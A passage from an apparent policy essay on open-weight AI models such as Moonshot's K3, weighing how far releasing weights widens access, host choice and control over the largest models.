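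The list of signatories fits this view. It includes three chipmakers (NVIDIA, AMD and Intel), the three largest American cloud companies, and most of the firms that rent out accelerators or serve models on them. According to AI Central, Palantir's chief executive attacked the prices of closed models while the company expanded a partnership with NVIDIA to build open-weight models for government agencies. Moonshot had not lowered K3's price by late November, despite competition from other hosts.

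Demand can also exceed what the developer can supply. Scientific American suggests that giving away a top model can make practical sense, and Moonshot's shortage of computing power is one possible reason. Other companies could serve the users Moonshot had to turn away, and Moonshot's licence entitles it to negotiate for a share of the largest hosts' revenue.

The reply is that customers of an open-weight model can change hosts, and that this option can restrain a host even if customers rarely use it. If a host raises its price, adds a filter or goes out of business, its customers can run the same weights with another host the same week. Customers of a closed model would have to find a different model and test everything again, as they did when Anthropic retired two versions of Claude. Airbnb told lawmakers that it used Chinese models only through approved American providers, so it could use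 Alibaba's model without sending data to Alibaba.

Anysphere is the best evidence that open weights can also spread the ability to build products. It trained Kimi K2.5 further for programming and sold the result as its own model, without paying for pretraining. SpaceX then bought the company at a valuation of $60 billion. But Anysphere was already well funded, and few people who download a trillion-parameter model could do the same.

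On this evidence, open weights make AI widely available and give users a fairly wide choice of suppliers, but they spread control over the largest models much less. The signatories' request for public computing power addresses that last problem more directly than their request to leave open weights unrestricted, because a university that is allowed to download K3 still needs eight suitable chips and an engineer to run it.
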